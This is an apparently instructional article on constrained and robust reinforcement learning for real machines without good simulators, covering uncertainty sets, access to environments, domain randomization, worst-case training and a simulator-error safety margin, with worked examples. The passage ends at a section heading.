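# Learning safe and robust policies from one real environment, without simulators or staged disturbances

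## Constrained reinforcement learning and the gap between training and deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Engineers apply it to systems such as robots, vehicles and power systems. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the learned behaviour must respect, such as a maximum speed for a robot's joints. Robust reinforcement learning aims for behaviour that still works well when the system changes, for example when a bearing wears or the floor is different. Engineers usually achieve robustness by training on many simulated versions of the system or by deliberately disturbing the learner while it acts. An engineer who has one physical machine, no good simulator and no permission to damage anything can do neither, and has to achieve both safety and robustness using ordinary operating data.

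### States, rewards and critics

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot, and the learner picks an action. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists this among the basic assumptions. A policy is the rule, possibly randomized, that picks an action based on the state.

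Each action earns a reward, a number that is large when things go well. The learner seeks a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one.

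An action may pay well now and leave the system somewhere bad. To take account of this, many methods train a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total discounted reward still to come if the learner takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The critic's estimates at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and the Bellman update, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, enforces this:

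Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy picks there. The average is over s′ and a′. Training moves the critic towards the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues prove that applying the update once to any two candidate critics shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same function from any starting point.

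Computing that average exactly requires the transition model, which nobody has for a real machine. Model-based methods first estimate the model from data. Model-free methods instead use recorded transitions, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. They put the observed next state into the target and rely on many transitions to average out the randomness of individual ones. A replay buffer stores the transitions so that training can reuse them many times.

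### A budget for cost

Constrained reinforcement learning represents safety with a cost that each action incurs alongside its reward. A second critic estimates future cost the same way the first estimates future reward. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023), the Bellman update for cost differs from the one for reward only in replacing r(s, a) with c(s, a).

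An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A robot in a corridor chooses to go fast. The next state is "centre" with probability 0.9, and from there the future cost is 0. With probability 0.1 it is "edge", where the future cost is 10. Going fast has no immediate cost, and there is no discounting. The ordinary target for the cost critic is then

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

A single recorded transition gives a target of 0 or of 10, never 1.0, but the mean over many records approaches it.

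A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts the two totals together. Write R(π, p) for the expected total discounted reward of policy π under transition model p, and C(π, p) for its expected total discounted cost. The problem is

maximize R(π, p) subject to C(π, p) ≤ B

where B is the safety budget. Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty. They maximize reward minus λ times the overspend, raising the weight λ while the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when there is room to spare.

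The constraint limits the average cost, so individual runs can still go far over budget. If the corridor robot has a budget of 1.0 and makes only this one choice, going fast just satisfies the constraint, even though one run in ten reaches the edge, where the remaining cost is ten times the budget. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state that the CMDP condition they build on gives no guarantee for each individual trajectory. They also note that expected cost cannot be observed directly, because that would take infinitely many runs, and their experiments estimate it from a finite number of evaluation runs.

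When a constraint limits only expected damage, how far individual episodes exceed the limit depends on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) works through a simple case in which every move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the learner moves right. Under a cap of c on expected damage, the best policy moves left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. If c is 5, that probability is 5/6. One episode in six then does no damage, and about 13 in a hundred do more than ten units, over twice the cap. Under a hard limit of 5, a policy can move left exactly five times and then right, which earns the same expected reward with no variation between episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general form of the hard limit, which requires the accumulated cost to stay below its threshold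 with probability 1. This is much stricter, and where chance can always produce a high-cost run, there may be no policy that meets it. The methods that combine safety with robustness have mostly kept the expected-cost form, in which certifying a policy as safe guarantees only that its average cost is within the limit.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does not by itself restrict what the learner does before it finds a good policy, and many algorithms exceed the constraint budget during training.

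### When the deployed system is a different one

Everything so far uses a single transition model p. The nominal environment, physical or simulated, is where the training data are collected, and the deployment environment is where the finished policy runs. If their transition models differ, a policy that met its budget in training is not guaranteed to meet it in deployment.

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues used the term "constrained model misspecification" for the combination of constraints and a mismatch between training and deployment. They knew of no earlier work on how such a mismatch affects a policy's ability to keep its constraints. The causes they list are wear and tear, miscalibrated sensors, and a simulator that does not quite match the machine. Their experiments imitate these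 by altering a simulated body. In one task, a cart must swing a pole upright within a velocity constraint, and they change the pole's mass or the damping of the cart's slide. In another, they lengthen a walking figure's torso or thigh.

A small change in probabilities can also reverse which action is best. In one of Grand-Clément's teaching examples, a system moves from a start state to either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0, and then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.9 in the nominal environment, training correctly selects action 1. If p is 0.1 in deployment, that policy reaches the good state on only one trip in ten, its return is a ninth of what it was in training, and action 2 would have been the better choice. This problem can't be detected from the nominal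 data, because those data accurately describe the nominal environment.

It helps here to separate three things that all go by the name of uncertainty, as Queeney and Benosman do.

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within one environment. Even when the probabilities are known exactly, the corridor robot sometimes ends up at the edge and sometimes does not, and more data do not remove this uncertainty. Risk-sensitive methods can account for it by penalizing policies whose outcomes vary widely, but they typically still assume that the environment stays the same.

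Estimation error, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data. After 100 recorded fast runs, the estimate of the edge probability has a standard error of 0.03, which leads to an error of 0.3 in the cost target. After 10,000 runs, both errors are ten times smaller.

Model uncertainty remains even when estimation is perfect. If the robot is deployed in a corridor with a polished floor, where the edge probability is 0.2, the correct target is 2.0, and the critic's estimate of 1.0 is only half that. Another 10,000 runs on the old floor would make the estimate of 1.0 more precise but would not correct the error.

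The source of the data determines which of the last two an engineer faces. Vignola and colleagues train on the system that must be kept safe. Its dynamics are unknown but fixed, so they can keep a set of plausible dynamics, require every policy they run to be safe under all of them, and narrow the set as episodes accumulate. This method guards against a worst case, as defences against model uncertainty do, but it addresses ignorance that more data can reduce. If the machine wears after training stops, the narrowed set still describes it as it was before the wear.

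### Guarding against a set of transition models

A robust formulation handles model uncertainty by replacing the single model p with an uncertainty set U, which contains all the transition models against which the policy is to be protected. The robust constrained problem, in the form that Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, adopt from Mankowitz and colleagues and others, is

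maximize the lowest R(π, p) over all p in U, subject to the highest C(π, p) over all p in U being at most B

An optimal policy has the best worst-case reward among policies that stay within budget under every model in the set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) still uses this formulation, with several constraints that each have their own threshold.

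The model that gives the worst reward need not be the one that gives the worst cost. A heavier load may slow the robot and reduce its reward, while a slippery floor makes it hit the walls. The problem then evaluates the policy's objective under the heavier load and its constraint under the slippery floor, even if no real deployment has both. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a milder version that takes the worst case only for cost and uses the ordinary expected value for reward. They recommend it where disturbances affect safety much more than performance.

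The definition has two limits. It takes the worst case over models, but the cost within each model is still an average, so a robustly safe policy can have single bad episodes, just as an ordinary safe policy can. The guarantee also covers only the models in U, and somebody has to choose U. A common choice, which Chen and colleagues describe, is every model within a prescribed distance σ of the nominal one. If the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two models give to any event, then σ = 0.1 in the corridor admits every edge probability from 0 to 0.2. This range just includes the polished floor, but at σ = 0.05 the guarantee no longer covers it.

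Chen and colleagues' theorems take σ as an input, so the data do not determine its value. The number of samples determines how close the learned policy comes to the best robust policy for a given σ. Setting σ too high also causes problems, because a larger σ adds models to U. This can only shrink the range of policies that keep within budget, and a large enough set may leave none.

### Rectangularity

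Most practical methods also require the set U to be rectangular. In the usual form of this condition, U is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, and the worst case may combine any member of one set with any member of another. Researchers often describe this as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities. Mankowitz and colleagues describe nature as able to choose new probabilities at every time step of a trajectory.

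The condition serves a computational purpose. Because the choices are independent, the search for the worst model in U splits into small searches, one inside each Bellman update, and the robust update still converges as the ordinary one does. Without the condition, this step-by-step method is generally unavailable.

A rectangular uncertainty set treats the transition probabilities in different states as unrelated, so its worst case can be something no physical system would do. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that these probabilities often depend on common underlying factors, so treating them as unrelated may be very conservative. For example, a corridor floor is polished along its whole length or not at all, but a rectangular set includes floors that are slippery only where slipping does the most harm.

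Grand-Clément's two-action system shows how much this can matter. Suppose p can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions reaches the good state half the time for every value of p, because any change in p raises one action's chance of success by as much as it lowers the other's. Rectangularity over states and actions allows p to differ between the actions. In the worst case, p is 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2, and the same policy reaches the good state one time in ten. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes a less restrictive version, s-rectangularity, in which the worst-case transition probabilities are chosen independently for each state but jointly for all the actions in that state. In this example, both actions must then share the same p, so the policy's value remains one half.

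The exaggeration errs on the safe side. A rectangular set that contains all the realistic models, along with some impossible ones, still yields a policy that is safe under the realistic ones, but the policy earns less reward. In the corridor example, which has one state and one action, rectangularity changes nothing. The worst case for going fast is still the allowed split between centre and edge with the highest future cost.

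## What access to an environment a method needs

Once an uncertainty set is defined, the learner still needs a way to find out how a policy would perform under the models in it. An engineer with a simulator can train a policy on a simulated polished floor and measure its performance there, while one with only the real corridor must work out the effect of polish from records made before anyone polished it. "Having a simulator" can mean several things, and including real machines and stored records, there are five kinds of access to distinguish.

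### Five kinds of access

A parametric simulator gives the most access. The user can change its physical parameters, so the learner can practise with a heavier load or a slippery floor. The learner also chooses its own actions and can start again at any time, and a crash damages nothing.

A fixed simulator has one set of physics that the user cannot change, perhaps because a vendor supplies it as a finished program. The learner can still choose actions, crash and restart. If the program can save and reload its internal state, the learner can also return to the moment before a slip and retry from there any number of times.

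A generative model provides that ability to retry most fully, because it returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner names. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from a simulator, which they define as a human-made environment that imitates the real one, in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. A simulator that only runs forward from its starting state is not a generative model. With a generative model of the corridor, the learner could request 10,000 samples of going fast from the edge without having driven there. All of those samples would still come from the old floor, because a generative model of the nominal environment does not let anyone change the physics.

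A physical machine provides live trajectories in one environment. The learner picks each action but has to act from the state the previous action left it in. To see what happens in an extreme state, it must reach that state each time. This makes robust learning harder. Lu and colleagues prove that some robust learning problems are tractable with a generative model but intractable from live trajectories alone.

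A human operator can make limited retries possible. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm manipulates objects that an operator has placed by hand. When the arm makes a serious mistake, the operator can return the objects to their starting positions and demonstrate the whole task from there. This works for the start of an episode, but an operator cannot restore the position and speed of an object that was falling.

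With a fixed log, the learner cannot change the physics or retry a state, and a human operator or an older controller has already chosen every action. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) warns that such logs may cover very little of the state space and will probably contain very few safety violations. A cost critic trained on a log without violations has no examples of what it is supposed to predict.

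### Matching methods to access

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, point out that earlier robust methods often need a training environment with adjustable parameters, or one that can sample the same transition several times. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, observe that most theoretical work on robust reinforcement learning assumes either a generative model or a log with broad coverage. They consider both assumptions impractical when the environment is unknown. The log would have to cover what the best robust policy does, which nobody knows beforehand.

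The table lists the least access with which each family of methods can run.

| Family of methods | Least access needed | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, which optimizes average performance over randomly drawn environments | Parametric simulator | Draws new physical parameters while collecting data |
| Worst-case training over several simulated environments | Parametric simulator | Looks for the parameters under which the policy does worst |
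| Adversary that distorts the simulation | Simulator that accepts disturbances | Pushes the simulated system towards failure |
| Adversary that replaces some of the learner's actions | Live trajectories, plus permission to act badly | Takes harmful actions at random moments |
| Resampling of next states | Generative model | Draws several next states for one action and picks among them by estimated value |
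| Most methods with proven sample sizes | Generative model, or a fixed log with broad coverage | Computes worst-case values from evenly spread data |
| Online robust learning (Lu and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues) | Live trajectories | Explores the nominal environment and computes worst-case values |
| Learned pessimistic model (Herremans and colleagues) | Live trajectories | Fits a transition model and distorts its predictions |
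| Altered copies of recorded transitions (Queeney and Benosman) | Live trajectories | Changes the recorded next state when computing a target |

Queeney and Benosman list adversarial training with replaced actions as needing an adversary but no simulator. In their comparison, the adversary took over with a probability of 5% at each step, which comes to about 50 deliberately bad actions per 1,000-step episode. A physical robot could carry them all out, but its owner might object, so access to an environment doesn't imply permission to use the method there.

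The entries for live trajectories describe what the algorithms require, so a method can qualify without having run on a physical machine. Herremans and colleagues trained and tested theirs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, without adjusting the physics during training. Their policies were often more robust than those from ordinary training but less robust than those trained against an adversary with access to the simulator. They had expected the adversary to produce more robust policies because their own method could not alter the simulation while it learned.

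### The argument for single-environment methods

Queeney and Benosman motivate their method by noting that fast, accurate simulators are not always available, that data may then have to come from the real world, and that an adversary could be dangerous there. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The deployment environment will differ from the nominal one.
2. The established ways to make a policy robust need altered environments or an adversary.
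3. Some systems have no adequate simulator.
4. On those systems, only ordinary interaction is acceptable.
5. So engineers cannot use the established methods on those systems.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise can fail for a particular system.

Deployment need not differ from training if the policy keeps learning on the machine it controls. Ankile and colleagues alternate between supervised work on the robot and retraining, so gradual wear would show up in the next round of data. This only helps while the supervision continues and the machine changes little during a round. A difference may also be harmless if the policy can measure it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, trained a controller for two flaps at the back of a model vehicle in a wind tunnel. They gave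 the policy the Reynolds number, a dimensionless quantity that rises with wind speed, and rescaled its other inputs to stay similar at different speeds. One policy then worked over a sixfold range of Reynolds numbers without retraining. When the relevant difference is known and measurable, an engineer can build it into the policy's inputs and may not need to plan for a worst case.

The premise about established methods would be false if a well-tested method achieved the same robustness from live trajectories alone. Queeney and Benosman set out to provide such a method. If it succeeds, the premise describes only older work, and the argument becomes a reason to switch to the newer kind of method.

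To refute the claim that a system has no adequate simulator, someone has to train a policy in simulation and show that it works on the hardware. Whether a simulator is adequate also depends on how it is used. Domain randomization can work with a simulator that is wrong in its details, as long as the range of simulated environments includes one close enough to the real environment. A simulator can also supply a starting point for training on the machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this combination in more than 100 real-world training runs on three robot platforms. An engineer who calls a simulator inadequate therefore needs to say which of these uses they mean.

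The claim that only ordinary interaction is acceptable does not hold for every system. An adversary could disturb some systems without harming anything. The owners of other systems will not let a half-trained policy act on them at all, which rules out every method that needs live trajectories, in addition to the established methods.

### How often a good simulator is missing

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that in the real-world settings they considered "there is rarely a good simulator". They said that data-centre cooling and the handling of deformable objects were too complex to model properly, and that an arm that assembles arbitrary objects would need too many different models. They concluded that learning on such systems must use data from the real system. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues extended this work in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world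 reinforcement learning* (2020). Their updated list of recurring difficulties includes delays, noise, changing conditions and operating costs, but no longer includes the lack of a good simulator. They still noted that there is often only one copy of the system, so an engineer cannot speed up training by running hundreds of copies in parallel.

Walking robots are the clearest counterexample to the strong version of the premise. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes work in which thousands of simulated robots learned to walk in parallel on a graphics processor, over gradually harder terrain, and the resulting policies transferred to a physical robot. Object manipulation, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted among the hard cases, has also become less clear-cut. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites OmniReset, which generates very diverse starting situations in simulation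 and produces policies that work on real hardware without further training. This does not show that the deformable objects and arbitrary assemblies in the 2019 paper are now easy to simulate.

Turbulent flow supports the premise much better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that engineers routinely transfer policies from simulation to reality in robotics and fusion plasma control, but call this "highly challenging" for strongly turbulent flow, which is chaotic and has structure at many scales. Their controller learned directly in the wind tunnel in 300 episodes of 40 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of flow. It reduced drag by 3.64%, compared with 2.00% for the best of three model-based controllers.

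In simulations of very fast flows, a learner can discover and exploit numerical errors in the flow solver, according to *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026). The resulting policy may score well because of an effect that does not occur in a real flow. Averaging over many parameter settings would not necessarily remove the error, since every setting runs on the same solver.

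An inaccurate simulator may still be good enough to produce a working controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports on a policy that ran an industrial heating network stably but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation. Whether that simulator was adequate depends on whether the operator cares more about stability or energy savings.

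The evidence supports the premise as worded, which requires only that some systems lack an adequate simulator. At least for robots, it does not support the 2019 claim that good simulators are rare.

### What ordinary interaction costs

If the data have to come from the machine, an engineer needs to know how much is practical to collect. Ankile and colleagues compiled the reported data budgets of several real-robot systems. The table below gives the range across the tasks they compared.

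| System | Human demonstrations per task | Reported robot time per task |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 20 | 20 to 31 minutes |
| ConRFT | 20 to 30 | 45 to 60 minutes |
| HiL-SERL | 20 | 1.25 to 2 hours |
| RL-100 | 31 to 200 | 8 to 31.5 hours |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because each team counted resets, pauses and computing time differently. Handling the equipment can take longer than the robot's motion itself. Ankile and colleagues timed one of their own sessions, in which an operator collected 200 episodes of a cable-routing task. The session took about 5.2 hours, three times as long as the 104 minutes of motion recorded.

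The short training times also depend on narrow starting conditions. Ankile and colleagues surveyed earlier systems for precise insertion tasks, which moved the object only a few centimetres between episodes. They tested a wider range in simulation, on a task where an arm fits a square nut over a peg. The learning algorithm behind HiL-SERL succeeded 84% of the time when the nut's starting positions covered a strip of 0.5 by 11.5 centimetres. When the nut could start anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres and the peg moved too, success fell to 0%. Human interventions raised these rates to 94% and 2%. An hour on a robot may therefore be enough to learn a task under one narrow set of conditions, but the data from that hour contain little about any others.

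Telrandhe and Sharma built a small robot arm and recorded the time each attempt at a task took, the total joint movement as a rough measure of wear, and whether a person had to step in. The arm moved a cube into a tray and back out again, so each task reset the other. In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. The failures took up 56% of the policies' running time because a failing policy kept going until its 48-second limit. The policies were already trained and did not change, so the figures describe the time, wear and human help that practice requires, not the speed of learning. A learner that starts with a worse policy would presumably waste more time.

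Most of these systems also need a person nearby. In the real-robot experiments of *Q-OIL* (2026), a supervisor rearranged the objects before every episode and took over with a hand controller when the robot was stuck or likely to fail, for up to 10,000 steps per task. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator had to watch every run, even as human corrections fell from roughly 15–20% of recorded transitions early in training to 0–3% near the end. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for supervision the "human bottleneck", because fatigue and expense limit how long a supervised robot can train. *Physical AI* describes one exception, a four-legged robot that learned to stand up and walk in one hour without resets by practising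 mostly inside a model it had learned from its own experience.

Supervision also changes the data. An operator who steps in just before a failure protects the robot but keeps the failure out of the replay buffer. The cost critic then trains on many near misses and few actual failures. Supervised data are therefore safer to collect than unsupervised data, but less informative about cost.

A robust method that needs only one environment may still need more data than the owner of a physical machine is willing to collect. Queeney and Benosman trained each policy for 1 million steps in one simulated environment. The largest HiL-SERL run in the survey by Ankile and colleagues used 36,000 transitions, about 1/28 as many. At the 15 steps per second that Ankile and colleagues recorded, 1 million steps would take 18.5 hours of continuous motion, or more than 55 hours at their three-to-one ratio. The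 comparison is rough because the HiL-SERL robots began with human demonstrations and had different tasks.

### When only ordinary interaction is acceptable

Whether an engineer can deliberately disturb a system depends on what a bad action can damage. High costs are a reason not to waste data, but they do not by themselves rule out disturbances. The flow in a wind tunnel, for example, can be very hard to simulate even though a bad action does little harm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) let a learner open or close air valves every 6 milliseconds to keep the flow from separating from a sloping surface. At the start of training, the learner opened the valves more or less at random. One version settled into a stable pattern after about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, which is two minutes of flow, not counting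 the pauses to update the policy. A second version, which used the usual discounted sum of all later rewards, had still not settled after 500 episodes. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) likewise trained a controller within minutes on a chaotic flow in a tabletop water channel, which avoided having to choose a simulation model.

In experiments like these, a badly timed puff of air makes the flow worse for a moment and probably breaks nothing. An adversary could take over the valves for 5% of the steps at little risk, so adversarial training is possible even though no good simulator exists. Mistakes in supersonic flight are more serious. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* gives unstart, in which the supersonic flow into an engine breaks down, and flutter, a destructive vibration of the structure, as examples of expensive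 failures. For such a system, it is plausible both that no good simulator exists and that staged disturbances are too risky.

Chemical plants allow even less access. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partially trained policies on production plants, for safety and cost reasons. It also rejects simulators as the main source of training data, because they miss realistic process behaviour, and recommends learning from historical records. The argument's conclusion holds for such a plant, since neither domain randomization nor an adversary can be used. But methods that learn from live trajectories can't be used there either, unless an engineer can adapt them to a fixed log. Most of that log will cover operation well inside the safety limits, because the existing controller kept the plant there.

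## Training across many simulated versions of the environment

Engineers who have a parametric simulator most commonly use domain randomization to prepare a policy for a different deployment environment. They choose which physical parameters to vary and set a range for each. Each training episode uses a new environment with parameter values drawn from those ranges, and the policy is trained to maximize average performance across these environments.

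### Domain randomization on a robot arm

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms, while the real puck weighed about 0.2. Masses and friction stayed the same throughout an episode, but the delay and the sensor noise changed at every step.

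Write ξ for one setting of all the parameters, p_ξ for the transition model it produces, and μ for the distribution from which the program draws ξ. The learner then solves

maximize the average of R(π, p_ξ) over ξ drawn from μ

Training took about 100 million steps and eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. At 0.04 seconds per step, a physical arm would have needed more than 46 days of continuous motion.

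Peng and colleagues then ran the policies on the real arm without further training. Most of the policies had a memory of earlier states and actions in the episode, which they could use to infer how the arm and puck were behaving.

| Policy and training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, all parameters randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Memory, arm masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
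| Memory, delay between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| No memory, all parameters randomized | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

There were few trials, but the differences were mostly large. Randomization made the task possible for a policy without memory, and holding just one kind of parameter fixed removed much of the benefit. The simulator was poorly calibrated, and the joints of the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when the researchers sent them the same commands. The best policy still succeeded in 91% of trials when the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

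### What an average can hide

Those experiments had no safety budget. Adding one by requiring the average cost over the simulated environments to stay within B would not guarantee safety in each environment, because the average can be low while one environment is dangerous.

In the corridor example, the budget is 1.0 and reaching the edge costs 10. Suppose the simulator has five floors, four rough ones with an edge probability of 0.05 and a polished one with an edge probability of 0.2. Going fast costs 0.5 on each rough floor and 2.0 on the polished one, so the average is

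(4 × 0.5 + 2.0) / 5 = 0.8

Training on the average allows going fast, even though this uses twice the budget on the polished floor. Adding more rough floors would lower the average further without making the polished floor any safer.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train on the worst environments instead. In each round, their algorithm draws 240 environments, runs the policy once in each, and improves the policy using only the worst tenth of runs by total reward. The aim is to maximize the average reward over the worst fraction of runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Training on the worst tenth from the start was unstable because the policy could not explore enough to find good behaviour, so they used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst tenth for the next 100.

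They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. A total reward of about 2,500 roughly means the hopper moves forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Training | Mean reward | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Average over all drawn environments | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
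| Worst tenth of the runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |

Concentrating on the worst tenth reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, from a level at which the hopper falls to one at which it stays up. The 5th percentile remained well below 2,500, so the hopper still failed in some cases.

EPOpt sorts runs by reward and has no separate safety cost. In the corridor, an engineer could apply the same idea to safety cost by looking only at the worst fifth of the floors. This fifth is the polished floor, where going fast has a safety cost of 2.0, so the learner would reject going fast. Sorting single runs, as EPOpt does, is less exact than sorting floors, because a run can also go badly by chance in an easy environment.

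### What the engineer has to know beforehand

Both methods need a parametric simulator. They also require the engineer to specify what will vary and by how much. Queeney and Benosman object to domain randomization for this reason, and because it lacks a robustness guarantee.

*Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes the usual way of choosing the ranges as tedious manual calibration, followed by trial and error until the task can be solved. Friction is especially hard to measure, so the paper's robot experiments used educated guesses, based on typical values for each material and on whether the simulated motion looked realistic. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that some physical properties change over time, so a value that was right at first may become wrong. Drawing parameters at random can also produce bodies that could not exist, such as ones with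 negative mass. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), most domain randomization methods cannot guarantee that their simulations are physically plausible.

Choosing which parameters to vary matters even more than choosing their ranges. The training objective includes only the transition models p_ξ, which all share whatever the engineer left fixed and whatever the simulator leaves out. A policy can therefore fail in an environment outside this family without losing any reward in training.

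Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that simulators commonly omit. For example, battery voltage drops under load and as the battery ages, which lowers the force the motors can produce. A policy trained with a perfect power supply may command an acceleration that the real robot can't deliver. Simulators also tend to model robot parts as rigid. They simplify how surfaces stick, slip and separate, and varying the friction coefficient does not correct a wrong model of contact.

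The physics engine also stays fixed. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* reports that researchers found notable differences when they moved a control policy from one engine to another, even for rigid bodies.

Randomization sometimes protects against changes the engineer did not include. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the hopper's torso mass fixed in training, varied the other three parameters, and then tested different masses. The policy worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training also varied the mass. But in the puck experiments, leaving out the variation in delay cut success from 89% to 29%. An engineer cannot tell from the simulator alone which result to expect.

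### A safety margin for the simulator's errors

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) keeps domain randomization but penalizes the policy where the simulator is likely to be wrong. The paper begins with a case in which every simulated environment is close to the real one but the trained policy is still unsafe.

In this example, the system moves from a start state either to a costly state or to a harmless one, and stays there forever. Each step in the costly state earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while the harmless state has neither. In every simulated environment, action 1 leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.5. In reality, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. (These are the values for an error of 0.1; the original example covers any error up to 0.25.)

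With γ = 0.9, reaching the costly state costs 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in total. Action 1 therefore costs 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 in simulation. If the budget is also 5.4, training picks action 1, since it earns more reward than action 2 and appears to stay within the budget. Its real cost is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which exceeds the budget. Training on the worst simulated environments would not prevent this, because they are all the same.

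We can bound such an underestimate by considering runs that follow a policy in the simulator for the first k steps and in reality afterward. At k = 0 the run is entirely real, and as k grows it becomes entirely simulated. Raising k by one replaces one real transition with a simulated one, so the expected cost changes only because that transition may lead to a different state. If V(s) is the real future cost from state s, the change is the discounted difference between the average of V after a real transition and its average after a simulated one.

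Two quantities limit this difference. The first, L, limits how quickly V can change: two states a distance x apart differ in future cost by at most L × x. The second is the Wasserstein distance W(s, a) between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The difference at each step is then at most L × W(s, a). Adding up the steps and averaging over the simulated environments gives

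real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average W

The average W covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Later steps count for less, and the weights add up to 1.

In the example, the costly and the harmless state are one unit apart and their future costs are 10 and 0, so L is 10 and the factor γL/(1 − γ) is 90. The simulators are wrong by 0.1 on the first step and correct afterwards. The first step has a weight of 0.1, so the average W is 0.01 and the added term is 0.9. The bound for action 1 is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3, which is over the budget. The bound for action 2 is 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, which is just within the budget, so a learner that knew L and W would choose correctly.

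Nobody knows L and W without data from the real system, so SPiDR replaces them with something a simulator can provide. At each step, the program gives the same state and action to n simulated environments with different parameters and records the next state from each. The disagreement v(s, a) is the variance of these next states, summed over the components of the state. The learner then trains on the penalized cost

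c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a)

where the coefficient λ sets the size of the margin. This λ is separate from the weight that some constrained algorithms put on overspending. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push can send it either way. Larger actions also tended to increase it.

### What the safety theorem assumes

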